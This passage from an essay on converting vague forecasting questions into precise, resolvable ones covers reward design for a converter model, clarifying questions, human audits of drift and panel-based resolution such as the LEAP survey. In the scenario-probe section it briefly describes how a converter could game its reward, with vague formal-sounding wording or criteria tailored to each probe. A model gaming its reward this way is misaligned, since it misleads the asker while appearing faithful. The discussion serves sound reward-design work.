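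Ren and colleagues count two kinds of unfaithful rewrite separately. A hallucination adds something that neither the query nor the history supports. Intent drift is a change that the history supports but that doesn't match what the person wants now. In their example, someone searches for "crepe cake" to find videos of people eating it. Rewriting the query as "dairy-free crepe cake recipe" is a hallucination, since nothing suggested a dietary restriction. Rewriting it as "how to make crepe cake" is intent drift, because the person had once watched recipes. Intent drift is narrower than specification drift, which would include both kinds.

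For an answer key, the researchers used people's own second attempts. They looked for cases in which someone typed a query, clicked on nothing, typed another and watched a video for more than ten seconds. Rules removed about half of these pairs, and panels of three language models accepted about a third of the rest, leaving 138,000. Another 461,000 examples taught the model when to leave a query unchanged. Training had three stages:

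1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict queries from people's histories, then to explain rewrites, and finally to write them directly.
2. It learned to prefer people's own second attempts, and rewrites that retrieved videos the person later watched, over rewrites that retrieved none of them.
3. In reinforcement learning, it earned 2 points for exactly matching the person's second query, 0.5 for correctly leaving a query alone and nothing otherwise.

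The test used 19,696 searches from the three days after the period covered by the training data. Overall accuracy includes correct decisions to leave a query alone, while the error rates are calculated only over queries that needed rewriting.

| System | Overall accuracy | Hallucination | Intent drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeFair, 2 billion parameters | 72.8% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 64.4% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
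| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 62.6% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| WeWrite, 2 billion parameters | 47.3% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Drift was more common than hallucination in every system tested, so a check for invented detail would miss most of the unfaithful rewrites. Gemini drifted less than WeFair partly because it rewrote fewer of the queries that needed rewriting. Their drift rates per attempted rewrite were almost equal, at 5.4% and 5.7%. The test data passed through the same filters as WeFair's training data, which probably favored WeFair. But in a ten-day trial on live searches, people retyped their queries 2.4% less often with WeFair than with WeWrite, the rewriter already in use.

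The most useful result for question conversion is that adding bonuses to an exact-match reward in the third stage lowered accuracy. In a comparison that skipped the second stage, exact matching alone gave 70.4% accuracy. When Ren and colleagues added half a point for rewrites that a trained judge model accepted as preserving the intent, accuracy fell to 48.6%, below the 55.5% from supervised training alone. Requiring four favorable verdicts from the judge raised it only to 50.8%. Bonuses for similar wording or for retrieving videos that the person later watched did even worse.

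Exact matching rejects many acceptable rewrites, but everything it rewards is right. With the judge, about 28% of the responses that training reinforced were wrong. The bonus also applied only to rewrites, which may have encouraged rewriting in general. Of the queries that needed no change, the model trained with the judge left 14% unchanged, compared with 55% for the model trained with exact matching.

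A converter can't be rewarded for matching a reference text exactly, because two faithful operationalizations will rarely share their wording. Feedback also arrives more slowly than in search. A searcher shows within seconds that a query failed by entering a second one, while the editor may not discover that her question was converted badly until a government has bought the newspapers. Her edits to a draft would be the closest equivalent to a second query, and a program could record them.

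### Agreement on scenario probes

Exact matching becomes possible when comparing yes-or-no verdicts. The asker would read a set of scenario probes, each describing a possible future, and answer her original question for each one. A resolver would apply the draft's criteria to the same scenarios without seeing her question or answers. The reward would be the share of scenarios in which the two verdicts match.

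Judging forty probes at 20 seconds each would take the editor about 13 minutes. She would need to do this only once, because her verdicts can score every draft the model writes for her question, whereas each new draft needs new ratings. The measurement would still be coarse, since versions that are 84% and 90% faithful differ by only two or three verdicts out of 40.

This reward comes closest to the definition of faithfulness, but a model could exploit it, for example by repeating the vague question with a formal-sounding phrase added, as in "Will the government crack down on the press, according to credible reports?" If the resolver happens to understand "crack down" as the editor does, their answers will match perfectly even though the criteria don't define it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a similar loophole in training models to write answers supported by sources. The reward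 was the share of supported sentences, and an uninformative sentence such as "The song was released" counts as supported. To discourage this in a converter, developers could have several resolvers read each draft separately and treat their disagreement as a failure to resolve.

A model that sees the probes could also learn to write criteria with an exception for each story, so the reward should use probes that the model never sees. The probes also can't cover a future that nobody thought to describe. If none of the 40 probes includes a newspaper sale, the jail count will score too well, and training will reinforce criteria that overlook such sales.

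Training needs thousands of questions, so developers will be tempted to replace the editor with a model that predicts her verdicts. The WeFair results are a reason for caution. A predictor that is right nine times in ten may be good enough to compare finished systems, but a converter trained against it would also learn from its errors. It might be safer to use the predictor only to choose which probes the editor judges.

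### Asking instead of guessing

If it's unclear whether the asker counts newspaper sales, a converter can ask, but it is hard to decide when an answer would be worth the interruption. Khebour and Krishnaswamy studied this in a shopping game where an assistant must identify which object a customer means. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. If one question would identify the object, asking it earns 0.9 in total. Guessing with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant should ask whenever p is below 95%.

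Most of the real training examples in the game needed no question, so always asking would also be wrong. A model trained to imitate an ideal player would make the same choices even if the penalty for asking changed. Khebour and Krishnaswamy therefore had a model with fixed weights write both a possible question and a possible answer, and used the game's rewards to train a small added component to choose between them. This component chose the right number of questions more consistently than two standard methods that also trained the model that wrote them.

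For an operationalization, the benefit of asking depends on how much the answer would change the draft. Suppose a converter can't tell whether its user means "crackdown" as the editor does or as the lawyer does, and considers both equally likely. It could offer the jail count alone, or a question that resolves yes after either ten jailings or a newspaper sale. The earlier figures give these rates of faithfulness:

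| Version | Editor's meaning | Lawyer's meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jail count | 84% | 92% | 88% |
| Jail count or newspaper sale | 90% | 82% | 86% |
| Best version after asking | 90% | 92% | 91% |

Asking raises expected faithfulness from 88% to 91%. If the converter were already 90% sure that the user shared the editor's meaning, asking would add only one percentage point. Asking which of four provinces the newspaper is based in could yield 2 bits of information, more than any yes-or-no question could, but would improve neither version.

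*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on this principle. It measures the value of information by the expected improvement in the result, not in bits. The assistant lists possible intentions, simulates the user's answers, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and replying. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences without any training. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users were also simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how patient real people would be.

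The same assistant asked fewer questions when users could correct its first attempt. A converter can often rely on such corrections, since the editor can reject a draft before forecasting starts. But she can correct only what she notices, so asking her directly about newspaper sales may work better than waiting for her to notice that the draft omits them.

Training can also teach a model what to ask. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started with complete descriptions of photographs. They hid 1 to 15 details of each and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request. The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter model, could question a simulated user who knew the full description. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description.

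With one question allowed per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, up from 28% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered only 14%, about the same as before training, so the gain came from asking questions rather than from better guessing. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered fewer details.

The researchers then tested it with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, the final descriptions improved about twice as much on a measure of similarity. People answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in about 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. Although there were fewer questions, both the questions and the answers were longer, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267.

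*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that training a model to predict users' responses, as well as to earn its ordinary reward, reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% on coding tasks and 17% on writing tasks.

A developer could adapt the hidden-details method by having askers write full accounts of what they would count as a crackdown, including arrests, closures and forced sales. A program would hide parts of each account and reward the model for recovering them. The main difference from the photograph study is that its participants could look at the target whenever they liked, while the editor may have no settled view about forced sales until someone asks. The wording of the question may then influence her answer.

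### Combining the signals

A reward for conversion has to combine several aims. One way is to give each possible outcome a value:

reward = P(right) − c × P(false no) − d × P(false yes) − a × P(annulled) − k × n

P(right) is the chance that the question resolves to the asker's answer, n is the number of clarifying questions, and c, d, a and k are penalties. Scenario probes would provide estimates of the four probabilities. There is no separate term for informativeness because the aim is to answer the original question, not to find cruxes for it.

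If both kinds of wrong answer carry a penalty of 1 and annulment carries none, version A scores 0.39 and version B scores 0.76. A would score higher only if the penalty for an annulment were more than four and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer. That could be reasonable on a platform where annulments anger thousands of forecasters, but hardly for the editor, who would rather hear "we can't tell" than be misled.

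A weighted average of resolvability and faithfulness is easier to get wrong, because A scores higher than B once resolvability has more than about 73% of the weight. A pass mark can also favor A, since a 95% minimum for resolvability would rule out B however faithful it was.

When the event is rare, a false no and a false yes need separate penalties. Suppose a crackdown has a 3% chance. A question that always resolves no is right in 97% of futures. Another question resolves yes for two of every three crackdowns but gives a false yes in 3% of futures, so it is right in 96%. If each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, the useless question averages 0.94 and the useful one 0.92. If a missed crackdown loses 5 points instead, the useless question averages 0.82 and the useful one 0.88. The editor should set that penalty, because it depends on what she would do with a warning.

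She should also set k, the penalty for each question the converter asks. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a three-point gain in faithfulness raises the expected reward by 0.06, so the converter should ask about newspaper sales only if k is below 0.06. A journalist on a deadline might set k higher and accept a less faithful conversion.

Developers would probably have to adjust the penalties after seeing what the model does. Ren and colleagues gave four times as many points for an exact rewrite as for leaving a query alone, because the model could otherwise have made a habit of leaving queries alone, which was easier. A converter might instead learn to annul too little or ask too much.

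A converter's developers would also need to know when to stop training. Wang and colleagues examined a 15-round run in which one model wrote problems and another solved them. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in the fourth round and then declined. Four common training measures, including the spread of rewards and the variety of outputs, gave no clear warning. Developers could set aside some askers and probes that never contribute to the reward, and stop when agreement with those askers no longer improves.

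## How human reviewers can audit a conversion

Even a well-trained converter will sometimes change what a person asked, so someone should check its work before anyone acts on the forecast. Reading only the finished question is a poor check. The jail count has a threshold, a source and a date, and a reviewer could check all three, find nothing wrong and never think of newspaper sales. Reviewers often can't compare the finished question with the original either. In the pipeline that Bosse and colleagues built, for example, the verifiers received only the refined question.

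Software experts miss omissions of this kind too. A formal specification describes what a program must do, precisely enough for a computer to check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required that the output contain no repeats and that every element in it appear in both lists. Expert reviewers labeled the specification "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Researchers found the gap with an automatic check that alters correct outputs and tests whether the specification rejects the altered versions.

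A more thorough audit of a forecasting question has six steps:

1. Keep the original question next to the precise one.
2. List every commitment that the precise question adds or drops, such as an actor, a threshold, a source or a period.
3. Ask someone who hasn't seen the original what the precise question is about.
4. Write scenario probes that might produce a false yes or a false no.
5. Have a second writer convert the original independently, and compare the two versions.
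6. Get the asker's approval of the changes that remain.

### What the conversion added and dropped

The reviewer needs the editor's message word for word, including her reason for asking. If the converter wrote several drafts, the last one should go next to her message and not next to the previous draft, because small changes can add up. For the jail count, the comparison looks like this:

| | Original question | Jail count | Change |
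|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The government | Anyone who jails a journalist | Broader |
| Action | Any kind of crackdown | Jailing | Narrower |
| Target | The press | People the organization counts as journalists | Narrower |
| Threshold | None | Ten in jail | Added |
| Source | None | The named organization | Added |
| Period | All of next year | December 1 | Narrower |

The list shows two changes that are easy to miss in the finished question. First, the question no longer mentions the government, so the count would include reporters whom a provincial prosecutor jailed against the cabinet's wishes. Second, it counts the journalists who are in jail rather than those the government jails during the year. Four are already in jail, so six new arrests could be enough for a yes. If the government freed those four and jailed nine others, the answer would be no.

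Dropped commitments are harder to notice than added ones because they leave no trace in the new text. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide from The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, contains an example that starts with the question "Could advances in AI lead to risks of very bad outcomes", such as suffering on a massive scale. The guide suggests asking instead how likely it is that at least 10% of humanity will die within some five-year period before 2100. The new question is much more precise, but it leaves out AI and any suffering that doesn't kill people. A forecaster who saw only this question would also have to consider pandemics and nuclear war. A follow-up question about how the risk varies with spending on computing power brings AI back.

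Like Kaliutau's checklist for model judges, the list makes a human reviewer consider each kind of change separately. But the reviewer records additions without automatically rejecting them.

### What an outsider thinks the question is about

Someone who knows the editor is worried about a press crackdown may read that concern into a question about the number of journalists in jail. The reviewer should therefore show the precise question to a colleague who doesn't know the original, and ask what it is meant to find out and what would make the answer yes. The colleague would probably say it is about whether more journalists will be in jail by the end of the year. Comparing that reply with the original question, "Will the government crack down on the press?", makes the difference obvious.

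The colleague shouldn't see a headline such as "Press crackdown in country A", because they could then describe the editor's concern correctly even if the resolution criteria had nothing to do with it.

Survey researchers do something similar in cognitive interviews, where a trained interviewer asks people how they understood a draft question and arrived at their answer. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that these interviews are slow and expensive. It also cites earlier research in which cognitive interviews and expert reviews predicted problems in real surveys better than checklists did.

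Language models can simulate the interviews at much lower cost. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) reports that a model can test a 20-question survey in under an hour for a few dollars. The simulated interviews found different kinds of problems than simulated expert reviews did, which suggests using both. A model would also be a convenient outsider for checking a forecasting question, provided its context excludes the earlier conversation.

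### Probes for a false yes and a false no

The list of changes suggests where to look for scenarios in which the two questions would have different answers. A narrower action or period can produce a false no, and a missing actor can produce a false yes. The reviewer might write these probes for the jail count:

| Scenario | Editor's answer | Jail count |
|---|---|---|
| Threats drive two critical editors into exile, and their papers stop covering politics | Yes | No |
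| The government frees the four jailed journalists and jails nine others | Can't say | No |
| The organization starts counting bloggers, so its total rises from four to twelve without a new arrest | No | Yes |
| Police jail thirty reporters in December of this year and hold them until the following December | No, that was this year's crackdown | Yes |

The editor should answer before she sees the right-hand column, or she may adjust her answer to match it. Someone else should apply the criteria without seeing her answers. The set should also include a few ordinary scenarios, because probes written to expose errors will make any question look bad. For the same reason, how often the answers differ on these probes is not an estimate of how often they would differ in reality.

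*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can confirm what they want from a program by judging examples. Its system, TiCoder, proposes what the program should do with a particular input and asks whether that is right. Suppose someone wants a program that accepts two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether it should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the person says no, TiCoder discards every candidate program that accepts three groups.

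Fifteen programmers each attempted three tasks, in which they had to find the one correct program among five or report that none was correct. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when they could first approve or reject two examples. When they had to supply the correct output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder. In one task, everyone who saw the correct output approved it, but half of those who had to write it got it wrong. This suggests describing a possible future to the editor and asking for a yes or no, instead of asking her to write her own threshold.

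The study had only fifteen participants, nine of them academics, although Lahiri calls them professional developers. The researchers assigned the tasks, so the participants weren't confirming their own intentions. One wrong approval also eliminates every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip examples they are unsure about. The editor needs that option too, especially for borderline cases like the nine new jailings.

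### A second conversion

A second writer who sees only the editor's message might produce a quite different question, such as one that resolves yes if country A jails at least five more journalists during the year or if any of its three largest newspapers gets a new owner. The reviewer can then look for plausible futures in which the two versions would resolve differently, such as a year with a newspaper sale and no arrests. Asking the editor about that scenario is particularly useful because the answer will support one version over the other. TiCoder similarly prefers examples that divide the remaining programs most evenly.

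Many differences in wording would never affect an answer. The reviewer should concentrate on those that could.

Agreement between two versions is reassuring only if the writers are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a strict version of this test for software. A model writes the specification independently in two formal languages, and the system accepts it only if a solver proves the two are equivalent. The paper warns that language models' errors are often correlated, so a majority vote among several attempts can reinforce the most common mistake.

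People can share blind spots too. Two forecasters who rely on press-freedom statistics might both choose to count jailed journalists, whereas a reporter who has worked in country A might think first of who owns the media. If models write both versions of the question, the models should at least come from different developers.

### The asker's approval

Once the reviewer has a list of changes and several revealing scenarios, the editor can make specific decisions instead of approving a paragraph of criteria. She might answer these questions:

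- Should a forced newspaper sale count?
- Should detentions that end before December 1 count?
- Should jailing a journalist for an ordinary crime count?

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*. Aporia is a programming assistant that turns a vague request into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors. It converts each answer into tests of the finished program. Fourteen programmers added features to a conference website, once with Aporia and once with Claude Code, an assistant that usually presents a written plan for approval. Both assistants used the same model.

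Afterward, the participants described how their website behaved without looking at it. With Aporia, 4.7% of their descriptions contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One person wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but anyone could open a paper's PDF. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia but didn't report a heavier workload. Nine of them said its questions raised points they hadn't considered. With Claude Code, one participant realized only during the later survey that "I was not careful enough to approve the plan".

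The study measured whether people knew what their program did, not whether it did what they had originally wanted. But an asker needs the same understanding of a converted question to give meaningful approval. Some of Aporia's questions were irrelevant or too obvious, so a reviewer should ask the editor only about changes that could affect her answer.

People may also be too willing to approve a well-written revision. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) had 26 people each write five requirements for a new programming tool. GPT-4o revised all 130, and participants generally rated its versions as closer to what they meant. They said 43% of the revisions added something important they hadn't mentioned, and 35% helped them understand their own requirement.

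The participants found factual or logical errors in only 7 revisions. Experienced users of such tools found 6 of these among their 50 requirements, while less experienced users found 1 among 80. The experienced users' requirements may have been harder to revise correctly, or the less experienced users may have overlooked errors. Mircea and colleagues had no independent count of errors, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Nine comments mentioned a loss of meaning or focus, so at least some people noticed drift in otherwise polished text.

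When the editor approves the conversion, she should therefore state what she is giving up, as in "I accept that a forced newspaper sale will not count." If she won't accept that, the writer can add newspaper sales to the criteria, and the reviewer should then check the new wording with fresh probes.

### How much reviewers miss

People find it harder to recognize a wrong specification than a right one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 programmers short functions with model-written assertions about their output. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment, and more experienced programmers did no better.

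Suppose 15 of 100 conversions have drifted, and reviewers have the same error rates. They would flag about 7 of the drifted conversions and 22 of the sound ones. About three quarters of the flags would be false alarms, and reviewers would miss about half of the drifted conversions.

Some of the assertions came with a comment describing them in ordinary language, but even exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy was 54% with vague comments, which left out part of the assertion, and 63% with no comment, though only the difference between vague and exact comments was statistically significant. People were still more confident with vague comments than with none. A reviewer should therefore judge a conversion before reading the converter's explanation of why it is faithful.

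In a follow-up study, ten programmers talked through their reasoning. In 18 of the 29 cases where they thought an assertion was wrong, they used an example it would handle incorrectly. When they relied partly or entirely on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. In the main study, people who caught a wrong assertion spent 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for people who accepted one. These results favor giving reviewers enough time and asking them for a counterexample.

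A checklist makes reviews more systematic but doesn't make reviewers agree. Survey researchers use the QAS-99, a checklist of 27 yes-or-no decisions about a draft question, such as whether it contains vague terms or lacks a time period. Roberts and colleagues applied it to 118 questions that students wrote for a questionnaire design course. The students reviewed their own questions, and GPT-4 and an expert reviewed all of them.

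| Reviewer | Problems flagged per question | Share of the expert's flags also raised | Share of own flags the expert didn't raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 22% | 25% |
| Students | 6.3 | 37% | 31% |
| Expert | 12.1 | – | – |

The students may have missed problems because they were novices or because they already knew what they had meant to ask. The expert's flags aren't a perfect standard either. On 30 of the questions, three experts agreed on an average of 72% of decisions. They agreed on only 66% of decisions about the clarity of the wording, which is closest to what an audit of a conversion checks. Roberts and colleagues also quote earlier research warning that the checklist encourages reviewers to flag too much.

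On those 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 62% of the problems the expert had flagged as likely to bias answers, such as sensitive wording, while GPT-4, an older model, found 21%. The two models agreed on 83% of all decisions, more than the experts did, but that doesn't mean they were more accurate. Two reviewers who each flagged 10% of questions at random would also agree 82% of the time, mainly because both would leave most questions unflagged.

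### Planted errors

An auditor can test how many changes in meaning reviewers catch by planting some. The auditor takes 40 conversions that askers have approved, changes the meaning of each, and mixes them in with the rest. One might now have a deadline in June instead of December, and another might no longer count newspaper sales. The mix should also include approved conversions left unchanged, to measure false alarms. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversions were altered.

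*LLMs for survey pretesting* used this design with 20 deliberately flawed questions and 7 sound ones from an established European survey. The best setup found 75% of the planted problems with few false alarms. Some models found more problems but were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones. Seven sound questions are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely, because a model that flagged none of them could still have a true rate as high as about 35%.

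If human reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted drifts, their estimated sensitivity is 60%, but it could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. Real drifts may also be harder to catch than planted ones.

The overlap between two reviewers' lists gives another estimate of how many drifts went undetected. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real drifts, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 6 of the second's 10, or 60%, so the first reviewer's 12 suggest a total of 12 / 0.6 = 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about 4 undetected. This assumes that what one reviewer misses is independent of what the other misses. If neither ever thinks of newspaper sales, for example, the true total will be higher.

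### From a sample to a drift rate

An auditor who can't check every conversion should check a random sample of those that will be used. If a sample of 100 contains no drift, the true drift rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate the chance of finding none is 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. For any sample with no drift, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

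This calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the upper limit rises from 3% to 5%. To bring it down to 1%, they would need to find no errors in 500 conversions instead of 300.

The same correction applies when reviewers do find drift. If they find 3 cases in 100 and catch 60% of cases on average, the estimated rate is 3% / 0.6 = 5%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%, even if the 60% sensitivity is exactly right.

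False alarms pull the estimate in the opposite direction. The full formula is:

drift rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of drifted conversions and flag three conversions in a sample of 100. If they never flag sound conversions, the estimated drift rate is 3 / 60, or 5%. If they wrongly flag 2% of sound conversions, the estimate falls to (3 − 2) / (60 − 2), or about 1.7%. The auditor can identify false alarms by checking each flagged conversion with its asker. If the askers confirm that all three drifted, the estimate remains 5%.

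An overall drift rate can also hide a serious problem in a small group of questions. Suppose 90% of a program's questions come from simple templates and 10% from vague originals like the editor's. A random sample of 100 would include about ten of the vague ones. Even if all ten were faithful, the drift rate in that group could be as high as 26%. A better audit would sample each group separately and include more of the vague questions.

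The audit result is the share of conversions that changed the question's meaning without approval. It doesn't measure how often, across possible futures, a converted question would resolve differently from what the asker meant. A conversion that gives the wrong answer only in the rare event of a coup therefore counts the same as one that fails to count most crackdowns.

### Labor and records

A full audit would probably take longer than resolving the question. A rough guess is 45 minutes: 8 for the list of changes, 3 for the outsider, 12 for the probes, 15 for the second conversion and 7 for the asker. Careful resolution took 13 minutes per question in the study by Bosse and colleagues. In the study by Roberts and colleagues, experts took about 15 minutes per question for the QAS-99 alone, while the model took less than one minute.

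Auditing all 1,499 questions from Bosse and colleagues' pipeline at 45 minutes each would take more than 1,100 hours, but auditing a sample of 100 would take 75. Models could draft the list of changes and the probes, and people could then judge them. For the editor's single question, 45 minutes is little time if she will use the forecast to decide whether to move her reporters.

A later reader should be able to repeat the audit and see where they would have judged differently. The record needs to include:

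- the original message with its context, every draft of the precise question, and the prompts and model versions that produced them;
- the list of added and dropped commitments, with the asker's decision on each;
- the outsider's description in their own words, and the second writer's version;
- every probe, with the asker's answer, the answer under the criteria, and the order in which people gave them;
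- how the auditor chose the sample, which errors they planted, and what each reviewer flagged;
- how long each review took, and the rule for deciding what counted as drift.

The asker's decisions should also stay with the question after the audit. Aporia keeps them in a list that users can edit, and participants rated that list as its most useful feature. If the editor later decides that forced sales should count after all, forecasters can see when the question changed and which earlier probabilities were for the old version.

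## Answering the vague question directly with a judge or panel

An audit can take 45 minutes and still leave the editor with a list of errors she has agreed to accept. She could instead skip the conversion and have forecasters give probabilities for the original question, "Will the government crack down on the press next year?" At the end of the year, someone she trusts would look at the facts and answer yes or no. This person would supply the judgment that Howard's clairvoyant, who could count the arrests, lacked.

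### The trade-off between ambiguity and alignment

Juan Gil makes the case for this approach in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. Step by step, the argument is roughly:

1. For some questions, any precise wording is likely to miss part of what the asker cares about.
2. Precise criteria leave an arbiter little or no discretion, so the arbiter must follow the letter even where it departs from the spirit.
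3. A vaguer question leaves room to follow the spirit.
4. A trusted arbiter will use that room to give the answer the asker would have given.
5. For such questions, some ambiguity therefore gets the asker's answer more often than precision does.

The first two premises fit the editor's case well, since anyone resolving the jail count would have to ignore a forced newspaper sale.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because an honest and competent arbiter can still mean something different by "crackdown" than the person asking. Suppose the editor appoints the lawyer, who would answer no in the 8 futures out of 100 in which friendly businessmen buy the newspapers, while she would answer yes. If they agree about everything else, his verdict matches hers in 92% of futures, compared with 84% for the jail count. That is an improvement, but he still means something different by the word than she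 does. Because the wording of her question hasn't changed, a reviewer would have no rewritten version to compare with the original.

The argument also depends on the arbiter being predictable. Gil notes that forecasters lose little if the spirit of a question is clear and they can expect the arbiter to follow it. Otherwise, they have to work out a definition before forecasting, and they lose points if the arbiter chooses a different one.

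Suppose 20 futures out of 100 are borderline, and the arbiter is equally likely to say yes or no in each. Even for a forecaster who knew everything that would happen in country A, the best forecast in those futures would be 50%. Her expected Brier score would be 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with zero on the jail-count question.

A judge may be unsure too. In the bet over cultured meat, the judge who finally settled the terms was still not sure the decision was right.

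### Arbiters and panels

The editor could be her own arbiter. Her verdicts define faithfulness, so no other arbiter could be more faithful. This works if the forecast is for her alone and nobody is betting on it. But her idea of a crackdown may change during the year, and forecasters would have to predict both what the government will do and how she will judge it.

An outside arbiter has less of a stake in the answer but may be under more pressure. A journalist living in country A might hesitate to say that a crackdown had happened, especially if it really had. Such an arbiter would be least reliable when there was a crackdown, which is the case the editor most wants to know about.

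A panel's answer depends less on any one person's nerve or vocabulary. Its members can also choose between written descriptions instead of answering yes or no. The editor might describe one year in which the government leaves the press alone, one in which it harasses reporters and one in which it silences them. At the end of the year, the panel would pick the description that fits best. Annulments should be rare because one description always fits best or ties for best, but a year of few arrests and many newspaper sales might fit none of them well.

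### The LEAP survey

The Forecasting Research Institute used a panel this way in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Its first survey, in mid-2025, included a question about how fast AI would progress, which is about as vague as the editor's. The institute wrote three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

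- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.
- **Moderate progress:** AI is an effective collaborator that can do almost all such jobs of up to five days and draft novels fit for a mainstream publisher.
- **Rapid progress:** AI can surpass the best human minds, and automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months.

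Respondents forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The original report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

But the respondents had predicted shares of a vote. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) pointed out that a forecast of 55% of the vote for Joe Biden doesn't give him a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Practically all of them would agree by then on whether it had, so someone who thought an eruption 51% likely might answer 100%,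 and someone who thought it 49% likely might answer 0%.

Another critic worked through an example with numbers. A respondent thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she gives a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If it doesn't, she still gives a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". For the vote share, the critic imagined a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid and 13 if it hadn't. The same beliefs then lead to different answers:

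| What the respondent forecasts | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Progress will be rapid | – | 23% |
| "Rapid" will be the panel's most common choice | 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 | 36% |
| Share of the panel that will choose "rapid" | (0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) / 57 | 37% |

(The critic gives 35% for the last answer, which seems to be a slip.) The average share is the best answer because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. Few people would work that out during a long survey.

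A reader also cannot work out the probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice from its average vote share. Suppose "rapid" gets 23% of the panel's votes on average across possible futures. If it gets 23% in every future, the probability is zero. If it wins with just over a third of the votes in some futures and gets none in the rest, the probability could be almost 69%.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the design as "intersubjective resolution", or scoring forecasts against a group's later judgment. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, so the institute could not score a direct forecast of rapid progress. It can instead score and reward forecasts of a panel's vote. Murphy also argued at first that the results could be presented as probabilities, provided the report made clear that they concerned the best-matching scenario.

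This defense is partly right, because an expected vote share of 23% is also the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". That would equal the chance of rapid progress if the panel were certain to be unanimous and right, but a panel choosing between three loosely worded descriptions is unlikely to be unanimous.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. An automatic summary below the announcement still contains the old claim that the scenario has a 23% chance.

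The correction fixed the description of the results, but it is still unclear which question people had answered. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster who took part said he had misread it. The published 23% may therefore mix vote shares with personal probabilities in unknown proportions. However, this was one of 18 questions, and the report's main findings have other support.

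Critics and authors still disagree about the scenarios themselves. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious for the lowest option and might push answers upward. Murphy replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Small changes in wording can matter. In a 2023 survey that Bouchard cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of very powerful AI by 2047 when the question was about automating "tasks", and by 2116 when it was about "occupations". Murphy thought it reasonable to treat those as different questions. Only a second version of the LEAP question, with a lower bottom scenario, could show how much the descriptions influenced the answers.

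### Asking for a verdict and reporting a fact

One remedy is to ask respondents separately for their own probability of rapid progress and for the probability that a panel will choose it. Only the second answer can be scored, but the first shows what they believe.

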